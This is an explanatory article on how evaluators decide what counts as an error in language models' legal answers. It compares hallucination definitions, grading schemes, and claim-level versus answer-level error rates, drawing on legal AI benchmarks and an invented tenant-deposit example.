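# Deciding what counts as an error in a language model's legal answers

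## What a legal answer contains and what grading it involves

Language models now answer legal questions for tenants, students and practising lawyers. Several research groups have tried to measure how often those answers are wrong, but their figures are hard to compare. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, examined research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the companies that dominate American legal research. Depending on the tool, between 17% and 33% of the answers contained a hallucination, which they defined as a false statement or a false assertion that a source supports a statement. Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Research Bench*, tested thirteen newer models on 413 research questions. The best of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, met every requirement on 42.9% of the questions. Counting any missed requirement as a failure gives a failure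 rate of 57%, but the same answers earned 85.4% of the available points.

Both of those last figures are right. They differ because they come from different decisions about what to count. To understand those decisions, a reader needs to know what a legal answer contains and what a grader does with it.

### The parts of an answer

In an invented example, a tenant in the state of Westmark has moved out of her flat and asks a model when her landlord must return the deposit. Section 12 of Westmark's Residential Tenancies Act gives the landlord 30 days from the end of the tenancy. Under an exception in section 14, if the tenant left no forwarding address, the 30 days start only when she sends one.

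A full answer has five parts. The first two are the rule, here the 30-day deadline, and the exception for tenants who left no address. The third is the application of both to the facts, which has to cover two possibilities because this tenant has not said whether she left an address. The fourth is the conclusion, which tells her to count 30 days from the end of the tenancy if she left an address, or to send the landlord one now if she did not. The fifth is the authority, the legal source that supports each statement of law, here sections 12 and 14. American law students learn nearly the same scheme as IRAC, for issue, rule, application and conclusion. German students write in a comparable "appraisal style", according to *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and machines grade written legal answers.

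All five parts depend on place and date. A neighbouring state might allow 60 days and have no exception. Westmark's legislature might cut the period to 14 days next January. A Westmark court might hold that an email address counts as a forwarding address, which would change the application, and perhaps the conclusion, even though the statute stayed the same. The kind of authority also varies. In common-law countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom, much of the law comes from earlier court decisions, while most of continental Europe relies primarily on codes and statutes. *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025), which assembled a test from Swiss law exams, had to take this difference into account.

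Magesh and colleagues describe an answer in which LexisNexis's tool mistakenly applied the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions, from the Supreme Court's decision in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. The Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022, so the answer would have passed only a few years earlier. The tool linked to a different case, which was real and had not been overturned, but which described the law as it stood under *Casey*.

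### Kinds of legal question

Some legal questions have a fixed answer. One of Magesh and colleagues' 202 queries asks who wrote the majority opinion in a 1994 patent case from Massachusetts. A grader only needs to look up the name, which doesn't change over time or from state to state.

Questions of settled doctrine, such as the tenant's, are about what the rule is. Lawyers in Westmark would agree on the answer, but they would word it differently and include different amounts of the surrounding law, so even here a grader has to judge whether two texts mean the same thing.

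Applying settled rules to new facts is harder for both the model and the grader. In a sample question from Drozdov and colleagues, a Virginia haulage company leases two refrigerated trailers from a finance company. The compressors fail, the manufacturer goes bankrupt and stops honouring its warranty, and the lease requires the haulier to keep paying whatever happens. The model must decide whether the haulier can stop paying and whether the finance company is liable for the defects. A yes or no on each issue would show little, so the grader has to follow the reasoning. The attorneys who wrote the question listed twelve points to check.

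Competent lawyers reasonably differ on some questions because the problem is new, the courts disagree or the statute is vague. Magesh and colleagues note that for some queries no set of documents settles the matter. In these cases, a grader can judge only whether an answer is defensible, meaning that a competent lawyer could support it with good reasons, even if the reference answer reaches a different conclusion.

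A question can also rest on a mistake. Magesh and colleagues asked the tools for a case holding that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels. A good answer has to reject that request.

The measured error rate depends on the mix of questions as well as on the grading. Averaged over the thirteen models that Drozdov and colleagues tested, 44.2% of answers to health-law questions met every requirement, against 14.9% in family law. The share was 20.4% for questions that required reconciling several authorities or conflicting ones, and 29.9% for the rest. Drozdov and colleagues also admitted a question only if its answer was objective enough for attorneys to agree on. This makes the grading more consistent but excludes strategy, client counselling and other legal work with no single right answer, so we can learn little from their figures about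 how models handle those tasks.

### How models produce answers

A model can answer from memory, using only what it learned in training. Magesh and colleagues give the example of asking for the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school desegregation case. That date appears many times in a model's training data. The date of an obscure case may appear rarely or never, but the model can still produce a realistic-looking year.

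In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches a database for relevant documents and passes them to the model along with the question, so that the model can base its answer on them. This helps, but it can also lead to a different kind of error, in which the answer cites a real source that does not fit the question. When Magesh and colleagues asked LexisNexis's tool for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, the tool returned a real case that a different judge had decided.

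An agent also chooses what to look up next. The agents in Drozdov and colleagues' test could search the web and a database of court opinions, open pages, store what they found and consult it again, for up to three hours per question. When each model instead answered in one go without any tools, the share of answers that met every requirement fell by 22.5 percentage points on average. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 42.9% to 8.7%. An error rate therefore describes a model together with its tools. Reporting the rate without saying what the model could search omits something that can matter more than the choice of model.

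### What a grader works with

To mark an answer, a grader needs an answer key, which may be a model solution, a list of required points, or both. Fan and colleagues used model answers that law professors at the University of Zurich had written for their own exams. For each question in *Legal Research Bench*, practising attorneys wrote a reference answer, averaging 536 words, and a list of about six supporting sources.

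They also wrote a rubric, a list of criteria fixed before grading begins. Their rubric consists of yes-or-no questions, about nine per answer on average, such as whether the answer states a particular rule, cites a particular statute or reaches a particular conclusion. A model solution shows one good answer but leaves the grader to work out which parts of it are essential, while a rubric specifies those parts in advance. Rubrics are also expensive, since each question, with its key and its rubric, took about four hours of attorney time.

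The grader may be a person, usually a lawyer or law professor, who can recognise a sound argument that the author of the key never thought of. Human graders are slow, though, and often disagree about the same answer. Many evaluators now use a model judge instead, which is a language model that receives the question, the answer and the key or rubric, and returns a score or a verdict on each criterion. Drozdov and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for all their scoring, after checking it against attorneys on a sample. Fan and colleagues had three models mark each exam answer and kept the lowest mark, partly to stop a judge from favouring answers by its own model family.

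### One answer, four verdicts

Suppose the model tells the tenant: "Your landlord must return your deposit within 30 days of the end of your tenancy, under section 21 of the Residential Tenancies Act. Landlords must also keep smoke alarms in working order." The deadline is right, but the citation is wrong because section 21 deals with rent increases. The answer also omits the exception for tenants who left no forwarding address. The sentence about smoke alarms is true but irrelevant to the question.

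Careful graders can judge this answer differently. One finds the "30 days" given in the answer key and marks the answer correct. Another has a rubric with three criteria (the deadline, the exception and a citation to section 12), finds that the answer meets one of them, and marks it partly correct. A third opens section 21, which the answer cites, finds that it covers rent increases, and marks the answer badly sourced. Magesh and colleagues would call the answer a hallucination for that reason, although the deadline is right.

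The fourth grader marks the answer wrong because of what the tenant will do next. If she left no address, the landlord's 30 days have not started. She will wait a month for money that is not yet due, perhaps threaten to sue, and never learn that she only had to send an address. Drozdov and colleagues take a similar view of legal research, where a missed exception can change the conclusion, so a mostly correct answer may not be very useful.

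These graders all seem careful, and they agree about every fact, including what the answer left out. But in a test of a hundred such answers, the first would report an error rate of zero and the fourth 100%. What the answer says about smoke alarms affects none of the four verdicts, though it would raise the model's score with a grader who counted true statements one by one.

### Why multiple-choice scores do not settle the matter

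Multiple-choice questions avoid these difficulties because a computer can mark them exactly. But a model offered 14, 30, 45 or 60 days gets full marks for picking 30, even if its written answer would have cited the wrong section and left out the exception. A model guessing at random would also get about a quarter of four-option questions right. Fan and colleagues therefore posed some of their questions with 4, 8, 16 and 32 options, to see whether models still found the right one when guessing was less likely to succeed.

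An early experiment shows how much results can differ between multiple-choice questions and essays. Choi and Schwarcz (2023), in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, gave law students exams with and without help from GPT-4, then the strongest model on the market. According to Nagl's account of the study, the help raised students' multiple-choice results by 29 percentile points but did not improve their essays. A news report reposted in Practice Source's *No Kidding!* gives the gain in percentage points instead. According to that report, 48 students first took a final exam unaided and then a different one with GPT-4. Practice may therefore explain some of the gain, but it should have improved the essays too.

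The experiment is old, and it measured students with help rather than a model's own answers. In a later randomised trial with about 100 law students, whose tasks included a written memo, newer AI tools raised overall performance by nearly 60%, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. Models do not always do worse on essays than on multiple-choice questions. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025), *ChatGPT Goes to Law School* (Choi, Hickman and colleagues, 2023) had ChatGPT sit four real exams by itself, and it averaged a C+ and did better on the essays. GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern on the American bar exam, where an estimate cited by Nagl put it at about the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays. A multiple-choice score is therefore a poor guide to written answers, which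 can be better or worse.

Magesh and colleagues kept some of the convenience by using bar exam practice questions, which have known answers, but they checked everything the tool wrote in reply. Those checks require a grader, which brings back the same kinds of disagreement as in the tenant's deposit example.

### The choices an evaluator has to make

Neel Guha, a law professor at Columbia, describes benchmarking, the testing of systems on a common set of tasks, as "a series of decisions about metrics, data, and methodological configurations" in Stanford HAI's *Legal AI’s Legibility Problem* (2026). For written legal answers, the decisions come in roughly this order:

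1. Which faults count as errors: false statements only, or also bad citations, omissions and irrelevant material?
2. Does the evaluator count faulty claims or faulty answers?
3. How serious must a fault be before the answer fails?
4. What goes into the answer key, especially where the law is contested, local or about to change?
5. Which people do the grading, and how much do they disagree?
6. Can a language model do the grading in their place, and how would anyone check it?
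7. How do the separate grades become a single figure, and how much uncertainty does that figure carry?

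## Deciding which faults count as errors

An evaluator first lists the ways a legal answer can go wrong and decides which to count as errors. The main candidates are a false statement of law, an invented authority, a real authority that does not support the claim, reliance on overruled law, a missing citation, an omission, acceptance of a false premise, and a refusal to answer. Nearly everyone would count a plainly wrong rule or an invented case. The others are debatable, and the choice of which to count can change which product looks best.

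### False statements of law

If a model tells the tenant that her landlord has 60 days to return the deposit, the answer is wrong and she may lose money by relying on it. Many false statements do no such damage, which is the case against counting every one as an error. For example, an answer might get the deadline right but misstate the year Westmark passed the Act.

Magesh and colleagues' grading instructions mark an answer incorrect if it makes any false statement, "whether material to the response or not". Graders therefore don't have to argue about which errors matter, but the rule treats a wrong date as seriously as a wrong deadline and gives long answers more chances to fail. Ten of the queries asked for a case citation in the format of the Bluebook, the American citation manual, and graders marked an answer incorrect if the year was off by one. That is reasonable when the user asked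 only for a citation, but much less so when the mistake comes at the end of a page of good advice.

### Faults in the authority

One reason to count invented authorities as errors is that courts have punished lawyers and unrepresented litigants for citing them. The problem has also persisted. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) found that citation hallucination rates did not consistently fall across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 did worse than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. Invented authorities are also easy to check. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), which classifies the errors of legal agents, gives the example of a model citing Article 1300 of a civil code that has only 1,260 articles. One argument against counting them is that the advice may still be right. A tenant who only needs to know the deadline might then be unharmed, but the argument is weak when someone will take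 the answer to court.

The greater danger is counting only invented authorities as errors, because that misses citations of real but wrong provisions. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, counts a citation as hallucinated only if the law does not exist or has no such section. By that definition, the 13 proprietary models it covers had hallucination rates at or near zero, even when they answered from memory. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, also tested models from memory, but they checked whether each cited provision was the right one. Only about half of the citations were correct, and the rest pointed to the wrong provision or to one that did not exist.

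A citation to a real authority that does not support the claim is harder to detect, because the reader has to open the source and understand it. In an answer to Magesh and colleagues, Westlaw's tool wrote that the Supreme Court, in *Robers v. United States*, had treated a lender's receipt of collateral as a return of part of the loan money. The Court had held the opposite. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) argues for counting such errors because even a subtle misstatement of what a court held can change the legal analysis.

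The objection is that support comes in degrees. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), whose categories come from court cases about hallucinated citations, treats a wrong page reference to the right case as a separate fault. *LexAgentHallu* does the same for a citation to the right article but the wrong paragraph. A lawyer could correct either in minutes. Magesh and colleagues were more lenient and accepted indirect support, such as a document that cites the applicable law. A citation that differs from the answer key may also be valid, since several sources can support the same rule.

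When an answer relies on overruled law, the source exists and may say exactly what the answer reports, but the rule no longer holds. Lexis+ AI, the LexisNexis tool, described a California decision on vehicle searches, *Arturo D.*, as good law and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, although *Lopez* overturned *Arturo D.* Magesh and colleagues counted such citations as faults, though they concede that an overruled case can still help a lawyer begin research. The one clear exception is when the tenant's dispute concerns a tenancy that ended before the law changed, because the old rule may then be the right one.

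Evaluators who check only the citations for overruled law can miss errors. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's tool often stated a proposition from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the software adds citations after generating the text and omits any that Westlaw has flagged as bad law, which would remove the citation that would expose the false statement.

Another reason to count missing citations as errors is that a lawyer cannot use an unsupported statement without finding the source, which is the work the tool was supposed to do. But lawyers do not cite authority for everything, and a tenant may not want any citations. Whether a model cites can also depend more on the test than on the model's legal knowledge. In *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026), Google's Gemma model included an article citation in 70.7% of its answers under one test condition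 and 5.3% under another, though its answers were about 71% accurate in both.

Requiring support for every sentence also creates false alarms. In *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test on Canadian case law, a model judge flagged claims that the source documents did not support. A review of a small sample found around 40% of the flags too harsh. One flagged sentence only restated what the user had asked about. Magesh and colleagues avoid this by requiring citations only for legal propositions that are relevant to the query and not trivial.

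### Omissions, false premises and refusals

The exception missing from the tenant's answer shows how much harm an omission can do, and omissions are common. In *From Benchmarking to Reasoning*, Le (2026) had law students classify the errors in 480 explanations that four models gave of Vietnamese statutes. Of the 594 errors they found, 165 were omissions of a core element or an exception and 71 were fabrications. The models date from around 2024 and were given the text they explained, so the proportions may differ for current models answering questions.

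An evaluator who counts omissions as errors needs an answer key that lists the necessary points. Every answer leaves something out, so without a key a grader can always think of another missing point, and only a very long answer could avoid being marked down.

A scheme that excludes omissions still has to deal with some of them, because an omission can turn a true statement into a false one. Lexis+ AI reported that a new Missouri law made unauthorised camping on state land a misdemeanour, and cited *Byrd v. State*. The governor had signed the law, but the answer did not mention that the Missouri Supreme Court struck it down in *Byrd*. Magesh and colleagues counted this as a hallucination. A strict grader could treat the tenant's answer the same way, since "your landlord must return your deposit within 30 days" is false if she left no address. Two graders could agree that the exception is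 missing and still disagree about whether the answer contains a false statement.

False premises are dangerous because a user who has misunderstood the law is unlikely to notice that the model has accepted the mistake. But making the acceptance of false premises a separate category of error may count the same fault twice, since an answer that builds on a false premise usually contains false statements too. A lawyer might also want the best argument for a position that the courts have rejected. In that case the model should say that the courts have rejected it, and then help.

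It is also hard to say how much correction is enough. For these questions, Magesh and colleagues accepted either a statement that no relevant authority could be found or a case holding the opposite. They therefore counted "I cannot find any information on this topic" as correct and "I cannot provide you with any information on this topic" as a refusal. The distinction is defensible, because users learn only from the first answer that the search found nothing. But it means a tool's stock wording can determine its score on a whole group of questions.

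A refusal leaves the user without help, and if refusals never counted, a tool that refused every question would have a perfect record. But a refusal misleads nobody, and it is sometimes the right response because the tool has no access to the law it would need. Counting refusals as heavily as false answers would also encourage guessing. Evaluators can avoid both problems by recording refusals separately and reporting them next to the error rate, not in an appendix.

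### The scheme of Magesh and colleagues

Magesh and colleagues combined their decisions on these faults into a two-step grading scheme. The grader first decides whether the answer is correct, incorrect or a refusal, a category that includes irrelevant answers. The grader then checks the sourcing of correct answers only. A correct answer is grounded if it cites valid, relevant authority for its key propositions, misgrounded if it cites a source for them that does not apply or that it misinterprets, and ungrounded if it gives no citations for them.

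| Correctness | Groundedness | Final label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Grounded | Accurate |
| Correct | Misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Correct | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| Incorrect | Not judged | Hallucinated |
| Refusal | Not judged | Incomplete |

If one proposition has no citation and another has a bad one, the whole answer is misgrounded, which is the more serious label. A missing citation does not count as a hallucination because it involves no false claim about a source.

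The scheme penalizes false statements much more heavily than omissions. One false statement makes an answer incorrect, even if the rest is good, while a true answer that only partly addresses the question counts as correct. The graders originally had a separate label, "partially correct", for answers that left out relevant information, but Magesh and colleagues merged it with "correct" before calculating their results. Their "accurate" answers may therefore have gaps. They use "incomplete" for refusals and answers with missing citations, not for answers with missing content.

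Most of the same researchers had used a simpler definition a year earlier. In *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), they asked four general-purpose models about randomly chosen federal court cases, including whether a case was real, which court decided it and who wrote the majority opinion. They distinguished answers that conflict with the user's prompt, the model's training data or the facts, but counted only conflicts with the facts as errors. They reasoned partly that a lawyer may welcome an argument absent from the training data but can never accept a misstatement of the law.

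Under this definition, an answer either is a hallucination or is not. The rates ran from 58% for ChatGPT 4 to 88% for Llama 2, both now old models. The definition suits questions whose answers a grader can look up, but it has no category for a true statement with an irrelevant citation. Magesh and colleagues added groundedness because the tools they tested were supposed to supply sources as well as answers. The 58% rate and the later rates of 17% to 33% come from different questions, tools and definitions of hallucination, so the gap between them does not measure progress.

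### What the vendors meant by hallucination

Companies used the word "hallucination" more narrowly. In response to the Stanford study, LexisNexis said that it promised "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". It meant that a linked citation leads to a real document in its collection. Jeffrey Pfeifer, its chief product officer, told LawNext, a legal technology news site, that the researchers had "taken a wider position" on hallucination and that the company's own analysis showed a much lower rate.

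A working link is useful because it lets the user check the source. But Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet this standard by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question. They also mention a user's 2024 report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases decided in 2025. Such citations would fail even this narrow test.

Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, was less consistent. A company press release defined hallucinations as responses that "sound plausible but are completely false", which would exclude half-true answers. Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, used the word differently when he said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". LawNext, which had interviewed him, published the remark in context, and it shows he meant that made-up case names and statutes had become rare. He was also talking about Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research,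 while the only Thomson Reuters tool tested in the first version of the Stanford study was Ask Practical Law AI, which searches practical guides. The company said this tool was not intended for researching cases and statutes.

The researchers later obtained access to AI-Assisted Research and found hallucinations, by their definition, in a third of its answers. Dahn's statement could still be true. Magesh and colleagues print ten Westlaw hallucinations, none of which involves an invented case. Nine misdescribe real authorities, and one invents a paragraph in a real set of court rules. The ten are illustrations, not a random sample, but they show how a tool could often mislead its users while almost never making up a case. The published tables do not count invented sources separately, so we cannot use them to calculate the rate under the vendors' definition.

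### Three error rates from the same answers

In the main text of their article, Magesh and colleagues report that Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers to 65% of queries, incomplete answers to 18% and hallucinated answers to 17%. For Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, the figures are 42%, 25% and 33%. For Ask Practical Law AI, they are 19%, 62% and 17%, which add up to 98%.

The discrepancy is cleared up by the appendix, which gives the number of hallucinated and incomplete answers out of 202. Ask Practical Law AI had 34 hallucinated answers (16.8%) and 128 incomplete ones (63.4%), leaving 40 accurate ones (19.8%). According to a note in the article, a second check of the grading raised this tool's accuracy from 19% to 20%, so the text probably retains some older figures. The text also gives Westlaw's accuracy as 41% in one place, but the counts work out to 42.1%.

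An evaluator can calculate at least three error rates from the counts. They can divide the hallucinated answers by all queries, divide them by the substantive answers (here, accurate plus hallucinated), or count every response that was not accurate as an error. The table also includes GPT-4, which the researchers tested without access to a legal database.

| Tool (spring 2024) | Accurate / incomplete / hallucinated | Hallucinated, of all queries | Hallucinated, of substantive answers | Not accurate, of all queries |
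|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 131 / 37 / 34 | 16.8% | 20.6% | 35.1% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 85 / 51 / 66 | 32.7% | 43.7% | 57.9% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 40 / 128 / 34 | 16.8% | 45.9% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4 | 98 / 17 / 87 | 43.1% | 47.0% | 51.5% |

Ask Practical Law AI ties with Lexis+ AI for the lowest rate of hallucinations over all queries. But it rarely gave an accurate answer, so it ranks last of the four tools when anything less counts as an error. GPT-4 has the highest rate of hallucinations over all queries, yet it answered more queries accurately than either Thomson Reuters product. Using the same 202 queries, a buyer who mainly fears being misled could rank the tools differently from one who wants questions answered.

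The rate for substantive answers is less certain than the others because the "incomplete" group mixes refusals with true answers that lacked citations, and an uncited answer is arguably substantive. If all 128 of Ask Practical Law AI's incomplete answers had been true but uncited, its rate would be 16.8% instead of 45.9%. The true figure is probably much closer to 45.9%, since the first version of the study, as LawNext quotes it, described this group as refusals.

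The rule for scoring responses to false premises also affects the results. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete responses to 20 of the 22 queries that contained a false premise. If all 20 were refusals, and an evaluator accepted any refusal as a proper response to a false premise, the share of the tool's answers counted as not accurate would fall from 80% to 70% without any change in its behaviour.

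LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the tests, and the figures are weak evidence of how either company's current products perform.

### What finer categories reveal

A single error rate cannot show an evaluator what to fix, so several researchers have divided errors into more classes. *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems* (Trautmann, Ostapuk and colleagues, 2024) uses six: factual inaccuracies, misapplied legal principles, procedural errors, reasoning errors, misattributions and misused legal terms. This scheme separates a wrong date from a wrong account of how an appeal works, and the two might need different fixes. Of 75 faulty answers in one part of the data, 59 contained a factual inaccuracy and 15 a reasoning error. Those proportions may not be typical, because the researchers had GPT-4o create the faulty answers by making subtle changes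 to good ones. The classifications also came from two models, which agreed exactly on the type of error in only 29% of cases.

Trautmann and colleagues, who work for Thomson Reuters, counted an answer as grounded if it was faithful to the documents the system had retrieved, whereas Magesh and colleagues required it to rest on law that actually governs the question. If the system retrieves an overruled case and the model summarises it faithfully, the answer is grounded by the first standard and misgrounded by the second. The first standard helps a developer find out whether the model or the search caused the fault, but the user gets a wrong answer in either case.

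Le's nine classes give more detail about what an explanation leaves out, because they separate missing core elements from missing exceptions. They also include oversimplification, misinterpretation, fabrication, failure to follow a cross-reference, internal contradiction, and irrelevant or incorrect examples. Claude 3 Opus scored highest for legal accuracy, at 4.71 out of 5, but also made the most errors, 196. Grok-1 made the fewest errors, 89, but the most fabrications, 28. It would therefore rank first of the four models by total errors but last by fabrications alone.

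All of these schemes assume that the grader can recognise an error. In *Gaps or Hallucinations?*, Hou, Jurayj and colleagues (2024) instead start with any difference between a model's text and the human text it is compared with, which they call a gap. They gave models the beginning of a court document and the cases it should cite, had them write the next paragraph, and compared the result with the original. A judge might cite three cases in a row for one point, while the model discusses each in turn. Hou and colleagues call this a target mismatch and do not treat it as an error unless the model adds something false.

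The researchers used a model to detect the gaps. It found at least one in about 96% of GPT-4o's paragraphs, and one that they classed as a hallucination in about 80%. The other 16% or so differed from the original only in acceptable ways, so a grader who demanded a close match would have wrongly failed them. The 80% figure is high partly because the researchers counted repetition, informal style and badly formatted citations as hallucinations. The detector also made mistakes, so the distinction between acceptable gaps and hallucinations is more useful than the percentages.

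More classes are not always better, because each one needs a definition and examples, and graders must be able to tell it from similar ones. An evaluator comparing products may need only a few, while a developer deciding whether to improve the search or the model needs more.

### A procedure for deciding

The evidence favours recording each fault separately and combining them only at the end, so that someone who disagrees with the evaluator's definition of an error can recalculate the rate without regrading every answer. The following steps do this for the tenant's answer from the previous section, which gives 30 days, cites section 21, includes a sentence about smoke alarms and doesn't mention the exception.

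1. **Decide who will rely on the answer.** Here it is a tenant without a lawyer, who will probably act on what she reads. A missing citation would matter less to her than to a lawyer writing a brief.
2. **Check whether the model answered.** If it refused, record the refusal, note whether it had access to the law it needed, and stop. This model answered.
3. **Look for a false premise in the question.** If there is one, record whether the answer corrects it. The tenant's question has none.
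4. **Mark false statements of law or fact.** Check them for the right place and date, and note whether each affects the conclusion. The 30-day rule and the sentence about smoke alarms are both true. The missing exception belongs under step 6, so that one fault does not count twice.
5. **Open the sources for the statements that matter.** Record whether each source is invented, irrelevant, out of date or missing. Section 21 is real but deals with rent increases, so the deadline is misgrounded.
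6. **Compare the answer with the key.** Record any missing point that would change what the reader should do. The forwarding-address exception is such a point.
7. **Ignore true but irrelevant material.** The smoke alarms earn no credit and no penalty.

For the main error rate, a sensible default is to count false statements, uncorrected false premises, bad authorities and omissions that would change the reader's next step. Refusals and missing citations should each have a separate rate, reported alongside the main one. For a research tool sold to lawyers, the main rate should also include missing citations, because the tool's purpose is to find authority.

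The answer to the tenant has the wrong citation and leaves out the exception. If the model had cited section 12 instead, a grader using Magesh and colleagues' scheme who read the 30-day rule as true would call the answer accurate, since a partial answer can still be correct under that scheme. Under this procedure, the answer would still be an error, because a tenant who left no address would not know that she has to send one.

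## Counting errors by claim or by whole answer

After deciding which faults count, an evaluator has to choose whether to count them by claim or by answer. A claim-level error rate is the share of claims that are faulty, while an answer-level rate is the share of answers with at least one faulty claim. Magesh and colleagues graded whole answers and marked an answer incorrect if it contained any false statement. Researchers who count claims usually report much lower error rates, even for the same answers.

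Suppose a tool gives ten answers of ten claims each, and two of the hundred claims are false. The claim-level rate is 2%. The answer-level rate is 20% if the false claims are in different answers and 10% if they are in the same one.

### The link between the two rates

Let p be the probability that a claim is faulty and n the number of claims in an answer. If faults are independent, so that one faulty claim makes another neither more nor less likely, each claim is sound with probability 1 − p and all n are sound with probability (1 − p)^n. The answer-level rate is therefore:

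1 − (1 − p)^n

If 2% of claims are faulty and faults occur independently, about 10% of answers with five claims contain at least one fault, as do 18% of those with ten, 33% with twenty and 64% with fifty. A long answer is therefore more likely to contain a fault than a short one, even if their claims are equally reliable.

In practice faults tend to cluster, because some questions are harder than others and a failed search can spoil several claims at once. The same number of faults then falls in fewer answers, so the answer-level rate is lower than the formula predicts. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a test of three general-purpose tools on questions about documents, found hallucinations in 12 of 40 answers. The faulty answers averaged four hallucinations each for Gemini, three for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT.

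Length can also change p itself. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at different lengths. About 5.5% of the facts were wrong at 100 words and 9.5% at 500, mainly because the model ran out of facts it could state reliably. A legal tool that can search for more material may be less affected.

### Eight retrieval systems

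Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, measured both rates for eight systems, combining two search methods with four models. The search methods were BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and E5, which ranks them by similarity of meaning. The models were GPT-4, GPT-5, Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8x7B, all well behind the best models of late 2026.

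The systems answered 317 questions, 149 in English on the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and 168 in French on Luxembourg's civil code. The questions come from a test set that the same researchers introduced in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026). GPT-4 wrote the questions and the answer key, and one legal expert checked them.

Software split the answers into claims and compared these with reference texts. Das and colleagues define a claim as faulty if it is unsupported or contradicted. They also report "strict" versions of both rates, which count only contradicted claims. Unsupported claims may still be true, unlike claims that contradict a correct statement of the law.

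| System (GDPR / civil code) | Claims per answer | Faulty claims, % | Contradicted claims, % | Answers with a faulty claim, % | Answers with a contradicted claim, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama | 10.6 / 6.1 | 4.6 / 17.9 | 3.5 / 5.0 | 29.5 / 45.8 | 20.8 / 24.4 |
| BM25 + Mixtral | 10.1 / 6.4 | 3.4 / 16.4 | 3.3 / 6.6 | 20.1 / 41.1 | 20.8 / 27.9 |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 13.5 / 6.9 | 2.9 / 4.1 | 2.3 / 4.4 | 30.9 / 15.5 | 14.7 / 20.8 |
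| BM25 + GPT-5 | 17.9 / 7.5 | 1.5 / 1.2 | 0.9 / 6.1 | 20.1 / 8.3 | 10.7 / 16.6 |
| E5 + Llama | 9.2 / 5.7 | 9.5 / 11.2 | 3.4 / 8.8 | 48.3 / 32.1 | 24.1 / 27.9 |
| E5 + Mixtral | 6.0 / 4.0 | 4.7 / 4.7 | 2.6 / 6.8 | 21.5 / 13.7 | 10.7 / 20.2 |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 6.9 / 4.3 | 3.0 / 3.3 | 2.5 / 4.4 | 20.1 / 9.5 | 11.4 / 14.8 |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 9.5 / 6.2 | 5.6 / 4.9 | 1.5 / 6.3 | 36.2 / 22.0 | 5.3 / 20.8 |

For BM25 with GPT-5 on the GDPR, 1.5% of claims were faulty and the average answer contained 17.9 claims. If the faults were independent, about 24% of answers would contain at least one. In the actual results, 30 of 149 answers (20.1%) did. If only contradicted claims count as faults, the share falls to 10.7%.

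Faulty claims cluster more strongly than the gap between 24% and 20.1% suggests. The 1.5% behind the 24% appears to be an average of each answer's own rate, in which an answer with three claims counts as much as one with thirty. Das and colleagues also list how many answers had one, two or more faulty claims, and those counts add up to 51 faulty claims out of roughly 2,670, or 1.9%. At that rate the formula predicts about 29%, or about 27% after a rough allowance for differences in answer length. Fifteen answers had two or more faulty claims, but fewer than ten would be expected if errors were independent. A lawyer who finds one fault in one of these answers has good reason to check the rest of it closely.

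The 1.9% is higher than the 1.5% because longer answers had a larger share of faulty claims, as in the biographies. Zhao and colleagues also found that one wrong fact made the next only slightly more likely to be wrong, with a correlation of about 0.1, and had no clear effect on the facts after that. If the same is true of legal answers, the errors cluster mostly because some questions are harder than others.

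Counting errors by claim or by whole answer can change which system ranks higher. On the GDPR, BM25 with GPT-4 had a lower error rate than E5 with Mixtral by claim (2.9% against 4.7%) but a higher one by answer (30.9% against 21.5%), because GPT-4's answers contained more than twice as many claims.

### Why some strict rates exceed the ordinary ones

The strict answer-level rate is higher than the ordinary one in five of the table's sixteen pairs, which would be impossible if every contradicted claim were also a faulty claim. For BM25 with GPT-5 on the civil code, the strict rate is 16.6% and the ordinary rate is 8.3%. The same thing happens in a second set of 142 questions written by a legal expert.

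Das and colleagues do not explain this, but the most likely reason is that the two rates compare claims with different texts. The ordinary claim-level rates are identical to a column in the paper that introduced the test set, and that column uses a formula from *RAGChecker* (2024). This formula counts a claim as a hallucination only if neither the answer key nor any retrieved passage supports it. A claim that contradicts the key is therefore not counted if one of the ten retrieved passages appears to support it, while the strict rate could still count it.

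Suppose the tenant had said she left no forwarding address, and the model told her the 30 days run from the end of her tenancy. The answer key would contradict this, but section 12, read without the exception in section 14, would support it. The claim could therefore be contradicted without being "faulty".

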